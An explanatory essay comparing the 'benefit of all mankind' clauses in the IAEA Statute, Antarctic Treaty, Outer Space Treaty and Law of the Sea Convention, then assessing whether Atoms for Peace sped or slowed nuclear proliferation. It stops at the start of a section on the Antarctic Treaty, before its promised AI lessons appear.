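# "Benefit of all mankind" clauses in nuclear, Antarctic, space and seabed law, and what they show for AI

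## What do the clauses say, and what do they legally require?

Between 1953 and 1982, during the Cold War, governments promised in speeches, statutes and treaties that nuclear energy, Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed would serve all mankind. A mankind clause is the wording in these texts that dedicates a place or technology to the interest or benefit of all mankind. Most of these clauses are a line or two long. A few impose specific obligations on states, while others only explain why a treaty exists. Lawyers still disagree about which kind the opening article of the Outer Space Treaty is.

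### The wording

The series begins on 8 December 1953, when the American president, Dwight Eisenhower, told the United Nations General Assembly in *Atoms for Peace* (1953) that atomic energy could become "a great boon, for the benefit of all mankind". He proposed that the governments with nuclear stockpiles contribute part of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article II of its Statute, reprinted in MCIS CNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2010), uses the phrase "throughout the world" in setting out the agency's objectives and does not mention "mankind".

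*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) refers to "mankind" in its preamble, the statement of reasons before the numbered articles. The Outer Space Treaty, whose formal title begins *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, uses the word in Article I. In *For the Benefit of All Peoples*, a Vienna master's thesis on that article, Töpfer (2026) notes that no earlier treaty had used the word in its operative part, the articles that create rights and duties.

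The seabed came last, in 1970, when the General Assembly declared it the common heritage of mankind in Resolution 2749. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the principle treaty law in 1982. The Convention calls the seabed and subsoil beyond any state's jurisdiction "the Area", and the International Seabed Authority manages the Area's resources. *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined* (Bird, 2025) traces the phrase from one document to the next, and *Inclusive Space Law* (Deplano, 2023) compares the Convention with the law of outer space.

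| Text | Date | Place in the document | Key wording | Addressee | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's speech | 8 December 1953 | A speech, with no legal force | "for the benefit of all mankind" | The governments "principally involved" in the atomic arms race | None; a proposal to contribute nuclear material |
| IAEA Statute, Article II | Approved 23 October 1956 | Operative article | "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world" | The agency | Seek to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy; ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance furthers no military purpose |
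| Antarctic Treaty | 1 December 1959 | Preamble | "in the interest of all mankind" | The signatory governments | None on its own |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article I | 27 January 1967 | Operative article | "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries"; "the province of all mankind" | Nobody by name; the beneficiaries are all countries | Explore and use space for the benefit of all; states dispute the content |
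| Outer Space Treaty, Article II | 27 January 1967 | Operative article | "not subject to national appropriation" | States | Make no territory of space, whether by claim, use, occupation or other means |
| Resolution 2749, paragraphs 1–5 | 1970 | General Assembly declaration | "the common heritage of mankind" | States and persons | Not binding in itself: no appropriation, and exploitation only under a future international regime |
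| Law of the Sea Convention, Article 136 | 10 December 1982 | Operative article | The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind | Nobody by name | Fixes the status from which the later duties follow |
| Law of the Sea Convention, Article 137 | 10 December 1982 | Operative article | Rights in the resources "vested in mankind as a whole" | States and the Authority | No sovereign claims; the Authority acts on mankind's behalf |
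| Law of the Sea Convention, Article 140 | 10 December 1982 | Operative article | Activities in the Area benefit mankind | The Authority | Share out financial and other economic benefits without discrimination |

### Owned by no one, or common to all

This wording draws on two ideas from Roman law. A *res nullius*, such as a wild animal, belonged to nobody until someone took it and became its owner. A *res communis*, such as the air or the sea, was common to everybody, so anyone could use it but nobody could own all of it. If an empty place is *res nullius*, the first state equipped to reach it may claim and keep it.

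In 1967, states plainly rejected the rule that whoever takes part of space first owns it. The rule they replaced it with is harder to name. Christol's *Important Concepts for the International Law of Outer Space* (1997) calls it *res communis*. Deplano prefers *res extra commercium*, by which she means an area that everyone may use and nobody owns, not even the international community. Martinez and Johnson, in *Is space a Global Common* (2026), agree that nobody owns space and find it absurd that humanity should hold title to the planets.

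If space were common property, whoever mined it might owe compensation to the other owners. On Deplano's reading, spacefaring states owe no such compensation and need only treat space as open to all and use it for the benefit of all.

Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed to the General Assembly in 1967 that the seabed be treated as the common heritage of mankind. Delegates first tried to fit the idea into the two Roman categories, but Bird recounts that by 1969 the UN's seabed committee had found them of very little help. One view in the committee was that common heritage implied something like a trust, with "international machinery" to run it. Another was that the concept was too new to mean anything in law, to which the reply was that "before their adoption, all legal concepts are devoid of legal content". The 1982 Convention followed the trust idea fairly closely,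 in that mankind holds the rights and the Authority exercises them.

The committee also discussed mining, which a ban on owning a place does not by itself forbid. Some delegates cited the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties as models because a ban on sovereignty would leave exploration and exploitation free. Critics answered that, without an international regime to regulate mining, states that lacked the means to mine would lose out. In the 1966 space talks, the French delegate, Deleau, had already asked whether "use" might include extracting minerals from the Moon, which he found hard to conceive at the time. The resulting treaty has no provision on the question.

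### Four promises under one word

A "mankind" clause can include at least four separate promises: no one may own the place, everyone may use it, they must use it peacefully, and those who profit from it must share the proceeds. Only the seabed regime contains all four.

| Regime | No one may own it | Everyone may use it | Use must be peaceful | Proceeds must be shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | No | Help with peaceful uses, through the agency | For the agency's own assistance | No |
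| Antarctica | No new claims; old ones stand where they stood | For scientific research | Yes | No |
| Outer space | Yes | Yes | On the Moon and other celestial bodies; in orbit, a ban on weapons of mass destruction | A duty to benefit all countries, without agreed content |
| Deep seabed | Yes | Yes, under the international regime | Yes | Yes |

The Antarctic Treaty froze the question of who owns Antarctica without settling it. Under Article IV, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support, weaken or create a claim to territory (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020). States also may not announce new claims or enlarge old ones. But no state had to give up a claim it already held, and the United States and Russia each still maintain a "basis of claim". Deplano counts Antarctica among the areas closed to national appropriation, which is right for new claims but too strong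 for the old ones.

The Antarctic Treaty restricts military activity more than the Outer Space Treaty does. It prohibits "any measures of a military nature" but lets military personnel and equipment support research, according to a summary by India's polar research centre, NCPOR. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty has a comparable rule for the Moon and other celestial bodies, banning military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there. Its rule for Earth orbit is much narrower. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction but does not mention other weapons, so a summary like "space is for peaceful purposes only" overstates the article's restrictions.

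The four regimes differ most on sharing benefits. The Antarctic Treaty, as Deplano points out, has no provision on it. Spacefaring states agreed in Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty to report the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which is a broad exception. Only the seabed negotiators provided for payments and created a body to distribute them.

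### Atoms for Peace concerned a technology

Eisenhower offered a share in a technology and some of the material needed to use it. He did not declare any territory common or renounce any claim. Governments would contribute from their stockpiles "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence", and he expected the first contributions to be small. The new agency would guard the material like a bank and allot it to agriculture, medicine and other peaceful work. A special purpose would be to bring electricity to regions short of power. He thought it a great virtue of the plan that it could start without a complete system of worldwide inspection, since attempts to set one up bred suspicion. Article III of the IAEA Statute keeps the general shape of the offer by authorising the agency to encourage and assist research, development and practical application for peaceful uses.

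Article II of the IAEA Statute places duties on the agency, whereas in Antarctica, in space and on the seabed states accepted limits on their own conduct. Even the article's bar on military use covers only assistance that the agency gives, requests, supervises or controls, so it doesn't reach a weapons programme that a state runs with its own material and engineers.

Promises about territory and technology also differ in practice. States can keep most of a promise about territory by refraining from certain acts. If nobody annexes the Moon, it stays open to latecomers. But a technology reaches other countries only if someone shares it or they develop it themselves, and Article II doesn't specify how much help the agency must give or which countries get priority.

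### Why a preamble binds less than an article

Governments give their reasons for a treaty in its preamble and set out what they undertake to do in its numbered articles. Another party can point to a duty if a state breaks an article, but there may be no such duty when a state acts against the spirit of the preamble.

Preambles still affect how courts interpret treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires interpreters to read a treaty's terms in their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose, and judges look for that purpose partly in the preamble. Töpfer cites the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment on whaling in the Antarctic as an example. In a 2006 judgment, the same court cited the Genocide Convention's preamble, which mentions mankind, in holding that the convention's obligations are owed to all states. The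 Antarctic preamble can therefore help settle the meaning of an unclear article, but it cannot create a duty that no article contains.

The delegates who drafted the space treaty understood this. In 1966 some of them wanted to move the benefit clause into the preamble. Kassem, the delegate of the United Arab Republic (Egypt's name at the time), objected that this would reduce the province of all mankind to a theoretical concept. He argued that it would have concrete meaning only in the body of the treaty, and the clause stayed in Article I.

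The clause's position did not settle the matter, though. When the treaty came before the United States Senate, Senator Hickenlooper asked whether countries that had paid nothing would receive the benefits of those that had. Arthur Goldberg, the chief American negotiator, answered that the clause stated a "goal" and contrasted it with the treaty's self-executing provisions, which take legal effect without further steps. This did not fully reassure the Foreign Relations Committee, which, according to Christol, recorded its understanding that the clause left the United States free to determine how it shares the results of its space activities. The committee stopped short of a formal reservation because Goldberg and Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned that other states would then add their own.

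Scholars are similarly divided. Deplano reports that states have largely overlooked the benefit clause, and that some writers have therefore concluded that it is only a moral obligation. Töpfer argues that it is binding and requires states to direct their activities towards the interests of all countries, excluding none, but does not oblige them to transfer technology or hand over a defined share of their profits. This middle position seems to fit the text best. The clause uses the word "shall" and appears in an operative article, so it is hard to dismiss as having no legal force. But it does not specify who must act, any amount to be shared, or a body that could set one. Deplano adds that the clause would be hard to enforce, because without criteria for sharing, a court could not work out which state had suffered an injury.

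### Province against common heritage

Christol traces the phrase "province of all mankind" to the Soviet draft treaty of 16 June 1966. The American draft of the same date mentioned the interest of mankind only in its preamble. The Soviet ambassador, Morozov, said that his country had always regarded its achievements in space as belonging to mankind as a whole. But a 1973 Soviet working paper gave the phrase a more limited legal meaning, defining the province of mankind as space that was available for the common use of all states and could not be jointly owned.

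Gabrynowicz, in *The "Province" and "Heritage" of Mankind Reconsidered*, a paper for a 1988 conference on lunar bases, writes that the Soviet Union never accepted the concept of common heritage and objected to its roots in "bourgeois Roman Law". The Soviet Union later distinguished sharply between "province" and "common heritage".

American officials did not make this distinction, at least in the 1970s. By Gabrynowicz's account, they generally took both phrases to mean an enlarged *res communis*, in which no state may appropriate the thing in question. Goldberg had told the UN's legal subcommittee in 1966 that the benefit clause would ensure that explorers published their findings and gave other nations access. Neither reading committed the United States to share revenue. Even so, many American observers came to fear that either phrase would let other countries claim what private companies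 had paid to extract. The official position has since hardened. In an executive order of April 2020, which Martinez and Johnson quote, President Trump declared that the United States does not view space as a "global commons".

Developing states read "province" to mean that all nations had vested rights in common resources and that states should divide those resources fairly. Many had gained independence after most international law was in place, and they argued that its older rules did not generally bind them. In the seabed negotiations, they led the move from "province" to "common heritage".

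The grammar helps to explain why. In Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, the subject of the sentence is "the exploration and use of outer space", so the activity is the province of all mankind. Resolution 2749 instead names the seabed itself, "as well as the resources of the area". Gabrynowicz describes this as a distinction between activities and material objects, and the UN's seabed committee had made much the same point about "province" in 1969. Töpfer looks for support in the French text, which uses *apanage* (a prerogative), and the Russian, which uses *dostoyanie* (a possession, or wealth). The French word does suggest an entitlement to act, but the Russian word suggests ownership at least as much, so the sentence structure is probably the better evidence. The National Space Society, an American advocacy group, uses the distinction to promote space development in its *"Benefit Sharing"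 Terms of Reference* (2023), arguing that open to all is "not the same as owned in common".

Governments have nonetheless kept arguing over what Article I requires. Deplano found three successive claims in the records of the UN's space committee. In the mid-1980s some delegations held that the clause obliged space powers to cooperate with developing countries and transfer technology to them. From the mid-1990s the view gained ground that every state has an equal right of access to space and that cooperation is voluntary, on terms the partners choose. Since about 2000 a further group has called for an international mechanism to share out extracted resources. Deplano finds that states mostly act in line with the voluntary view and that demands for compulsory technology transfer have almost disappeared.

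Countries also no longer divide into the same camps. In the recent submissions to a UN working group on space resources that Bird compares, China listed only data and research as benefits to be shared, which is close to what Goldberg described in 1966. The Soviet Union had rejected the phrase "common heritage", but Russia now maintains that nobody can own resources taken from space, and it looks to the Moon Agreement of 1979 for benefit-sharing. That treaty, which few states have ratified, applied common heritage to the Moon.

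### The four regimes in order

- **Atomic energy.** Eisenhower spoke on 8 December 1953. The IAEA Statute won approval on 23 October 1956 and entered into force on 29 July 1957.
- **Antarctica.** The twelve governments signed their treaty on 1 December 1959, and it entered into force on 23 June 1961.
- **Outer space.** The General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on 13 December 1963. The treaty followed on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October of that year.
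- **Deep seabed.** Pardo made his proposal in 1967, the General Assembly passed Resolution 2749 in 1970, and the Law of the Sea Convention dates from 10 December 1982. In March 1987 it still had only 30 of the 60 ratifications that it needed. On 28 July 1994 states adopted a further agreement, which dropped the compulsory transfer of mining technology.

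## Did Atoms for Peace slow the spread of nuclear weapons or speed it up?

Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons at first and slowed it later. For its first two decades it spread reactors, materials and training under fairly weak conditions, and some of the countries that received help, including India, went on to build bombs. From the mid-1970s suppliers attached stricter conditions to the same trade, so a country that relied on imported fuel had more to lose by seeking a weapon. The programme did not shrink the American and Soviet arsenals, although Eisenhower had offered it partly for that purpose.

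It was also a second attempt. In 1946 the United States had proposed to put dangerous nuclear activity everywhere under international ownership.

### The Baruch Plan

The idea came from a committee that the US government set up in January 1946 under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its chief technical adviser. Its report that March proposed an Atomic Development Authority. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the authority would have owned and controlled all the world's uranium and thorium mining, overseen research and production plants, searched for hidden weapons work and licensed countries that wanted peaceful nuclear energy.

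The committee chose to control uranium because it did not expect secrecy to last. Physicists in other countries would work out how to make a bomb, but they could not make one without uranium, and experts at the time believed the ore was scarce. The committee also wanted the authority to stay at the front of nuclear research, because inspectors who only policed other people's work might not recognise a new route to a weapon.

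President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, who had advised Presidents Wilson and Roosevelt, to present the proposal at the United Nations. Baruch made it tougher by adding automatic punishment for violators, which in the Carnegie Endowment's view (2005) went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would destroy its own bombs last, once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one.

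Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would give up nuclear weapons first and set up international control afterwards. Each plan put most of the risk on the other country. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building weapons in secret.

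The veto was just as hard to settle. Soviet officials already thought the United States had an unfair advantage in the Security Council, and without a veto they could not have blocked sanctions against the Soviet Union. They also did not want Western inspectors in their country.

Stalin would probably have refused a gentler version too. He had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, during the 1946 talks. In October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Molotov then suggested adding a call for permanent international control with its own inspection bodies, and Stalin approved it on 9 November.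 But the inspectors were to work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to offer a reasoned alternative so that the United States would gain nothing politically from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

The Americans did not move much either. They disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the authority itself or on the order of the steps, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. American troops were going home while Soviet troops were still in Europe, and the bomb seemed to make up for the difference in troops. At the end of December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with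 the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. At the meeting, Gromyko repeated his objection on the veto (Kihss, 1946). The Soviet veto in the Security Council then ended the plan's chances.

Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". A former scientific adviser to the French delegation recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet Union proposed a less ambitious bargain in 1947, closely resembling the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, but the other side rejected it.

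### Eisenhower's smaller offer

By December 1953, a plan that depended on keeping nuclear knowledge from other countries no longer made sense. The Soviet Union had tested several atomic devices, at least one involving thermonuclear reactions, and Eisenhower told the General Assembly that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others".

Eisenhower also meant the international bank of nuclear material he proposed to slow the arms race. The contributing governments, including the Soviet Union, would agree in private talks how much each would hand over. Material in the bank could not go into a warhead, so in theory each contribution would leave a government with less material for weapons. Eisenhower said he would submit to Congress any plan that would, among other things, "begin to diminish the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles".

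The proposal's weak point was that it put no limit on production. A government could give the agency one tonne of material, make two more, and end up with a larger stockpile. Eisenhower said in the speech that the American stockpile was growing daily. The bank could reduce stockpiles only alongside a disarmament agreement, and the proposal did not lead to one.

Both arsenals grew enormously instead. Summerscales writes that the arms race between the early 1950s and the mid-1980s resulted in well over 50,000 weapons. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker in nuclear security, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the two superpowers were still targeting each other with 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended. Eisenhower's offer may have improved the tone of diplomacy for a while, but these numbers make it hard to argue that it slowed the race between the countries that already had the bomb.

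The agency that opened in 1957 was also much weaker than the one the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed, because it regulated and inspected nuclear activity but did not own the world's nuclear material. By then prospectors had found far more uranium than anyone expected in 1946, so an international body could no longer realistically control all the mines.

Most nuclear help went directly from one government to another rather than through the IAEA. Governments sold or gave each other reactors, fuel and training under bilateral agreements. The United States had negotiated such agreements with 39 nations by the time governments met to settle the IAEA's Statute. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counted more than 2,000 worldwide between 1950 and 2000. So the supplier, more than the agency, decided who received nuclear technology and on what conditions.

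### What the suppliers wanted

The Soviet government dismissed Atoms for Peace as propaganda meant to preserve Western dominance in nuclear technology. American documents partly support that charge, though they also suggest that officials sincerely wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, quotes a December 1957 National Security Council report that argued American pre-eminence in civilian nuclear technology would help win acceptance for effective safeguards. A 1974 government study made the same case for commercial exports and listed "dependence on external supply" among their advantages.

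These documents present influence abroad and nonproliferation as parts of one policy. The customer would get electricity, and the United States would get a say in how the customer used its reactors. The Soviet Union similarly used fuel supplies and safeguards to control its allies' nuclear programmes.

Alliance politics also shaped who got help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that suppliers used nuclear trade to strengthen allies, enemies of their enemies and, where the supplier was a democracy, fellow democracies. His data on bilateral agreements strongly favoured this explanation over the idea that suppliers followed nonproliferation norms and preferred countries unlikely to build weapons. In his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, he found no significant evidence that oil producers were more likely to get nuclear assistance.

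This makes it harder to see Atoms for Peace as a gift to all mankind. A poor country with no strategic value to a nuclear supplier was not an obvious customer, however much it needed electricity.

### The treaty bargain and India's test

In the early 1960s most forecasters expected many countries to build the bomb. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to make one had yet resisted the temptation. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a list of eight countries that might acquire weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then, and India followed in 1974.

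The superpowers shared an interest in limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965 and led to the NPT in 1968. States that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share weapons technology, and the other signatories promised not to acquire weapons. In return, the nuclear states agreed to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline, and the treaty called for technical cooperation on peaceful uses. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology.

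That right can cover enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, and reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both have civilian purposes, but both also produce the material for a bomb. A state can therefore come very close to a weapon without breaking the treaty.

Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence because it marked a boundary but did little to stop anyone from crossing it. France and China stayed out, as did several countries with active weapons programmes, including Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

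India had also never joined the NPT, so it did not breach the treaty in 1974 when it set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosive". It had received foreign help for civilian purposes, and by Miller's account it had used its energy programme to justify building the fuel-cycle facilities that eventually gave it material for weapons. Every reactor that runs on uranium makes some plutonium. A government can say, perhaps truthfully, that it will separate the plutonium for use as fuel, and later decide to make a bomb from it.

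India is the strongest single case for the claim that civilian help could speed up the spread of weapons. How much time the help saved is less clear, because India had its own scientists and engineers and might have built a bomb without it, only more slowly.

The test also changed the terms of nuclear trade. In 1974 exporters drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. The next year, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and incentives to build weapons. The main suppliers began meeting in London, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary rules for sensitive exports. During the 1970s the United States opposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller writes that in each case it either prevented at least part of the export or won stronger safeguards.

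Only three more countries acquired the bomb after India: South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa has since dismantled its six warheads. That leaves nine nuclear-armed states today, far fewer than almost anyone predicted in 1963. Atoms for Peace explains little of this on its own, because American security guarantees, Soviet control of Eastern Europe and the threat of sanctions also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

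### What inspectors can check

IAEA safeguards start with the plant operator's records of how much nuclear material comes in, goes out and stays on site. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. A government that wants to secretly take plutonium from a store that inspectors know about has to falsify the records and get past the seals and cameras, and inspectors may still detect the loss at their next measurement.

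The measurements need special instruments. In the mid-1960s Bob Keepin, a physicist who had worked at the IAEA, founded a programme at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, to develop ways to measure nuclear material without destroying the sample. All IAEA inspectors still train there on these kinds of instruments.

Safeguards have come to cover more facilities over time. If a supplier requires inspections only of the reactor it sold, the customer can build an identical one that isn't inspected. In 1978 the United States closed this gap for its own customers by requiring safeguards on all of a country's nuclear facilities, including those that came from elsewhere. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992.

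Even a rule that covers all of a state's nuclear material depends on inspectors knowing where that material is. Under a basic safeguards agreement, the state declares its material and facilities, and the agency inspects what the state has declared. North Korea began building a reactor in secret around 1980. American intelligence noticed the construction in 1982 but did not realise until 1984 that the reactor was a larger type, better suited to making plutonium. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not formally notify the IAEA of its reactors until 1992. The agency's analysts concluded that it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs by then.

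Seals and cameras could not have caught this, because inspectors had never been inside the buildings. Iraq had also hidden a weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA found that Romania had secretly extracted plutonium. In response, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and faster access. States choose whether to accept it, and 140 have done so, according to Robichaud.

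Iran fits neither the open nor the secret pattern neatly. Work on its first power reactor, at Bushehr, began in 1975 and stopped during the Iran–Iraq War, when Iran began a weapons programme. Iran has since used the NPT's promise of peaceful technology to defend its right to plants that can produce bomb material.

### What the statistics can show

Individual cases can support either side, so political scientists have tried counting. They disagree partly because they have counted different things.

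In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied almost every kind of peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement. He found that countries with more of these agreements were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

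Matthew Kroenig studied a much narrower category that he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, which covers transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. He too found that recipients were more likely to get the bomb. This is the least surprising of these results, since such assistance helps directly with the hardest part of building one. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported in 2014 that the IAEA's technical aid was similarly associated with weapons programmes when it concerned the fuel cycle, meaning the production and processing of reactor fuel. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of studies that included this one, stated the result more strongly, writing that the aid "actually increases the probability" of proliferation.

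This evidence is hard to interpret because governments do not hand out nuclear help at random. A country that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian technology first. If many such countries do so, help and weapons will be correlated even where the help made no difference. Selection can also make nuclear help look safer than it is. Suppliers may refuse the customers they trust least, and they favour allies, who often have less need of a bomb because a nuclear power protects them. Researchers can adjust for wealth, rivalries and alliances, but they cannot directly measure what a government secretly intended when it signed an agreement.

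Miller asked instead whether generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, makes a country more likely to seek weapons. His data cover 6,198 country-years (one country in one year) from 1954 to 2000. He also compared how 17 weapons programmes ended up, and used American records to see whether countries with reactors got different treatment from intelligence agencies and under sanctions.

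| Miller's comparison | No nuclear energy programme | Nuclear energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction too | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
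| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 15.2% | 48.1% |
| Country-years of weapons pursuit under US nonproliferation sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

In the second row, the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme is more than twice as high for countries with reactors. But the percentages imply only about four new programmes in those countries and eleven in countries without reactors. If reactors made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten.

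Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. Miller therefore ran nine logistic regressions, which estimate how much each factor multiplies the odds of an event, pairing each of three measures of an energy programme with each of three sets of controls. The estimated effect of nuclear energy was negative in seven of the nine, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of them.

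Nuclear energy looks worst on his measure that includes reactors under construction. Before controls, this measure has a coefficient of 1.0, which multiplies a country's odds of starting a weapons programme by about 2.7. Once he accounts for wealth and industry, the multiplier falls to 1.4, which would raise the chance from 0.20% to about 0.28% a year. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by 7.24 in the same model.

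These results are evidence against the fear that nuclear power quickly leads to nuclear weapons. They cannot rule out a modest effect, because so few countries have ever started a weapons programme. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power, but notes that most of his estimates are small and negative, whereas they would be large and positive if the fear were correct.

Miller's comparison of successful and failed weapons programmes is less reliable. North Korea briefly had a power reactor under construction in the early 2000s, and Miller chose not to count it as an energy programme. Counting it as one changes the success rates to 50% with an energy programme and 28.5% without.

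The individual histories support him better. He lists 28 countries with nuclear energy programmes that never pursued weapons. Of the countries that did pursue them after 1954, only five had begun an energy programme beforehand, and only Argentina had a power reactor running. Scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

Miller's result and Fuhrmann's can both be true. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor, so Fuhrmann counts them as recipients of help and Miller counts them as countries without an energy programme. Miller also deliberately leaves out research reactors, which makes sense because his question is about electricity. But research reactors and training were part of what the suppliers gave away. His findings therefore do not rule out that Atoms for Peace as a whole sped up the spread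 of nuclear weapons.

Israel shows how much the definition matters. From the late 1950s, France secretly helped it build a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Israel had no nuclear energy programme, so Miller counts it as a country that got the bomb without one. But it did receive the kind of foreign nuclear help that Kroenig studied.

### When dependence worked

Power reactors may bring a country closer to the bomb technically, but Miller argues that they also discourage it from building one, because a civilian programme attracts attention and makes the country dependent on others. Reactors are large and visible, they need foreign parts, and most run on enriched fuel that only a few countries make. A government that starts a weapons programme alongside them is more likely to face suspicion, and can lose its electricity supply as well.

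The intelligence figures in the table fit the first half of this explanation, with a qualification. American analysts were much less likely to underestimate a weapons programme when the country had an energy programme, but they overestimated more often and were not significantly more accurate. Exaggerated suspicion may be just as inconvenient as correct suspicion for a government hoping to use civilian reactors as cover. Miller also warns that he could use only declassified assessments, which may not be typical.

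Sweden is his most interesting case of dependence. In the late 1940s it designed its civilian programme partly to produce plutonium for weapons. But its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and military use would have gone against the spirit of the agreement between the two countries. Sweden also needed a reprocessing plant, which it could not justify on civilian grounds until 1975 because its programme was so small. By 1963 Swedish officials had worked out that reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper. The fuel came with American safeguards, and the United States kept the price low to encourage this choice. Sweden's energy programme, which was meant to hide a weapons option, ended up making that option very expensive.

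Taiwan and South Korea had both begun weapons programmes shortly before they turned to nuclear energy in the 1970s. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials present said the government had to accept American demands. Nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea also faced pressure from Canada, which threatened to withhold reactors unless South Korea dropped its planned reprocessing plant. Both governments abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

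Miller calls these easy cases for his argument because the countries were allies or friends of the United States. Taiwan and South Korea also feared losing American protection and aid, and that fear may have mattered more than reactor fuel. In the collection that Gartzke and Kroenig introduced, Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found evidence that nuclear security guarantees reduce the incentive to build a bomb. The effects of security guarantees and fuel supply are hard to separate when the same government provides both.

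Dependence restrained governments much less when they had other options or the United States had other priorities. South Africa used its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant and then made weapons material there. It faced sanctions, but its leaders believed that ending the weapons programme would not lift them, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid. The United States imposed nonproliferation sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s and later waived them for geopolitical reasons.

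A determined government could also build a bomb without power reactors. Centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, need no reactor and are fairly easy to hide. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enrichment and acquired much of the technology unnoticed. American analysts were watching for the civilian route, and a 1983 CIA report judged that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor.

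Most of these restraints came years after Eisenhower launched his programme. France chose reactors that could make weapons plutonium without foreign supplies, and it faced no American sanctions, partly because it got the bomb before China's 1964 test hardened American policy. The suppliers' club, the 1978 export law and Congress's mandatory sanctions came later still. Miller's evidence of restraint therefore applies mainly to nuclear trade from the 1970s onwards. In the 1950s and 1960s, countries could often get the technology with far fewer conditions, so Fuhrmann's warning seems more accurate for those years.

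## Did the Antarctic Treaty keep the Cold War off the continent?

Since the Antarctic Treaty entered into force in 1961, no country has fought over the continent or set off a nuclear explosion there, and inspectors have visited its stations many times without reporting a military base. This is partly because the treaty defused a territorial dispute that had already led to gunfire and gave each superpower the right to inspect the other's stations. But an Antarctic base would have been expensive and of doubtful military value, so the Soviet Union and the United States gave up much less by signing than they would have by agreeing to nuclear disarmament.

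### Seven claims and two refusals

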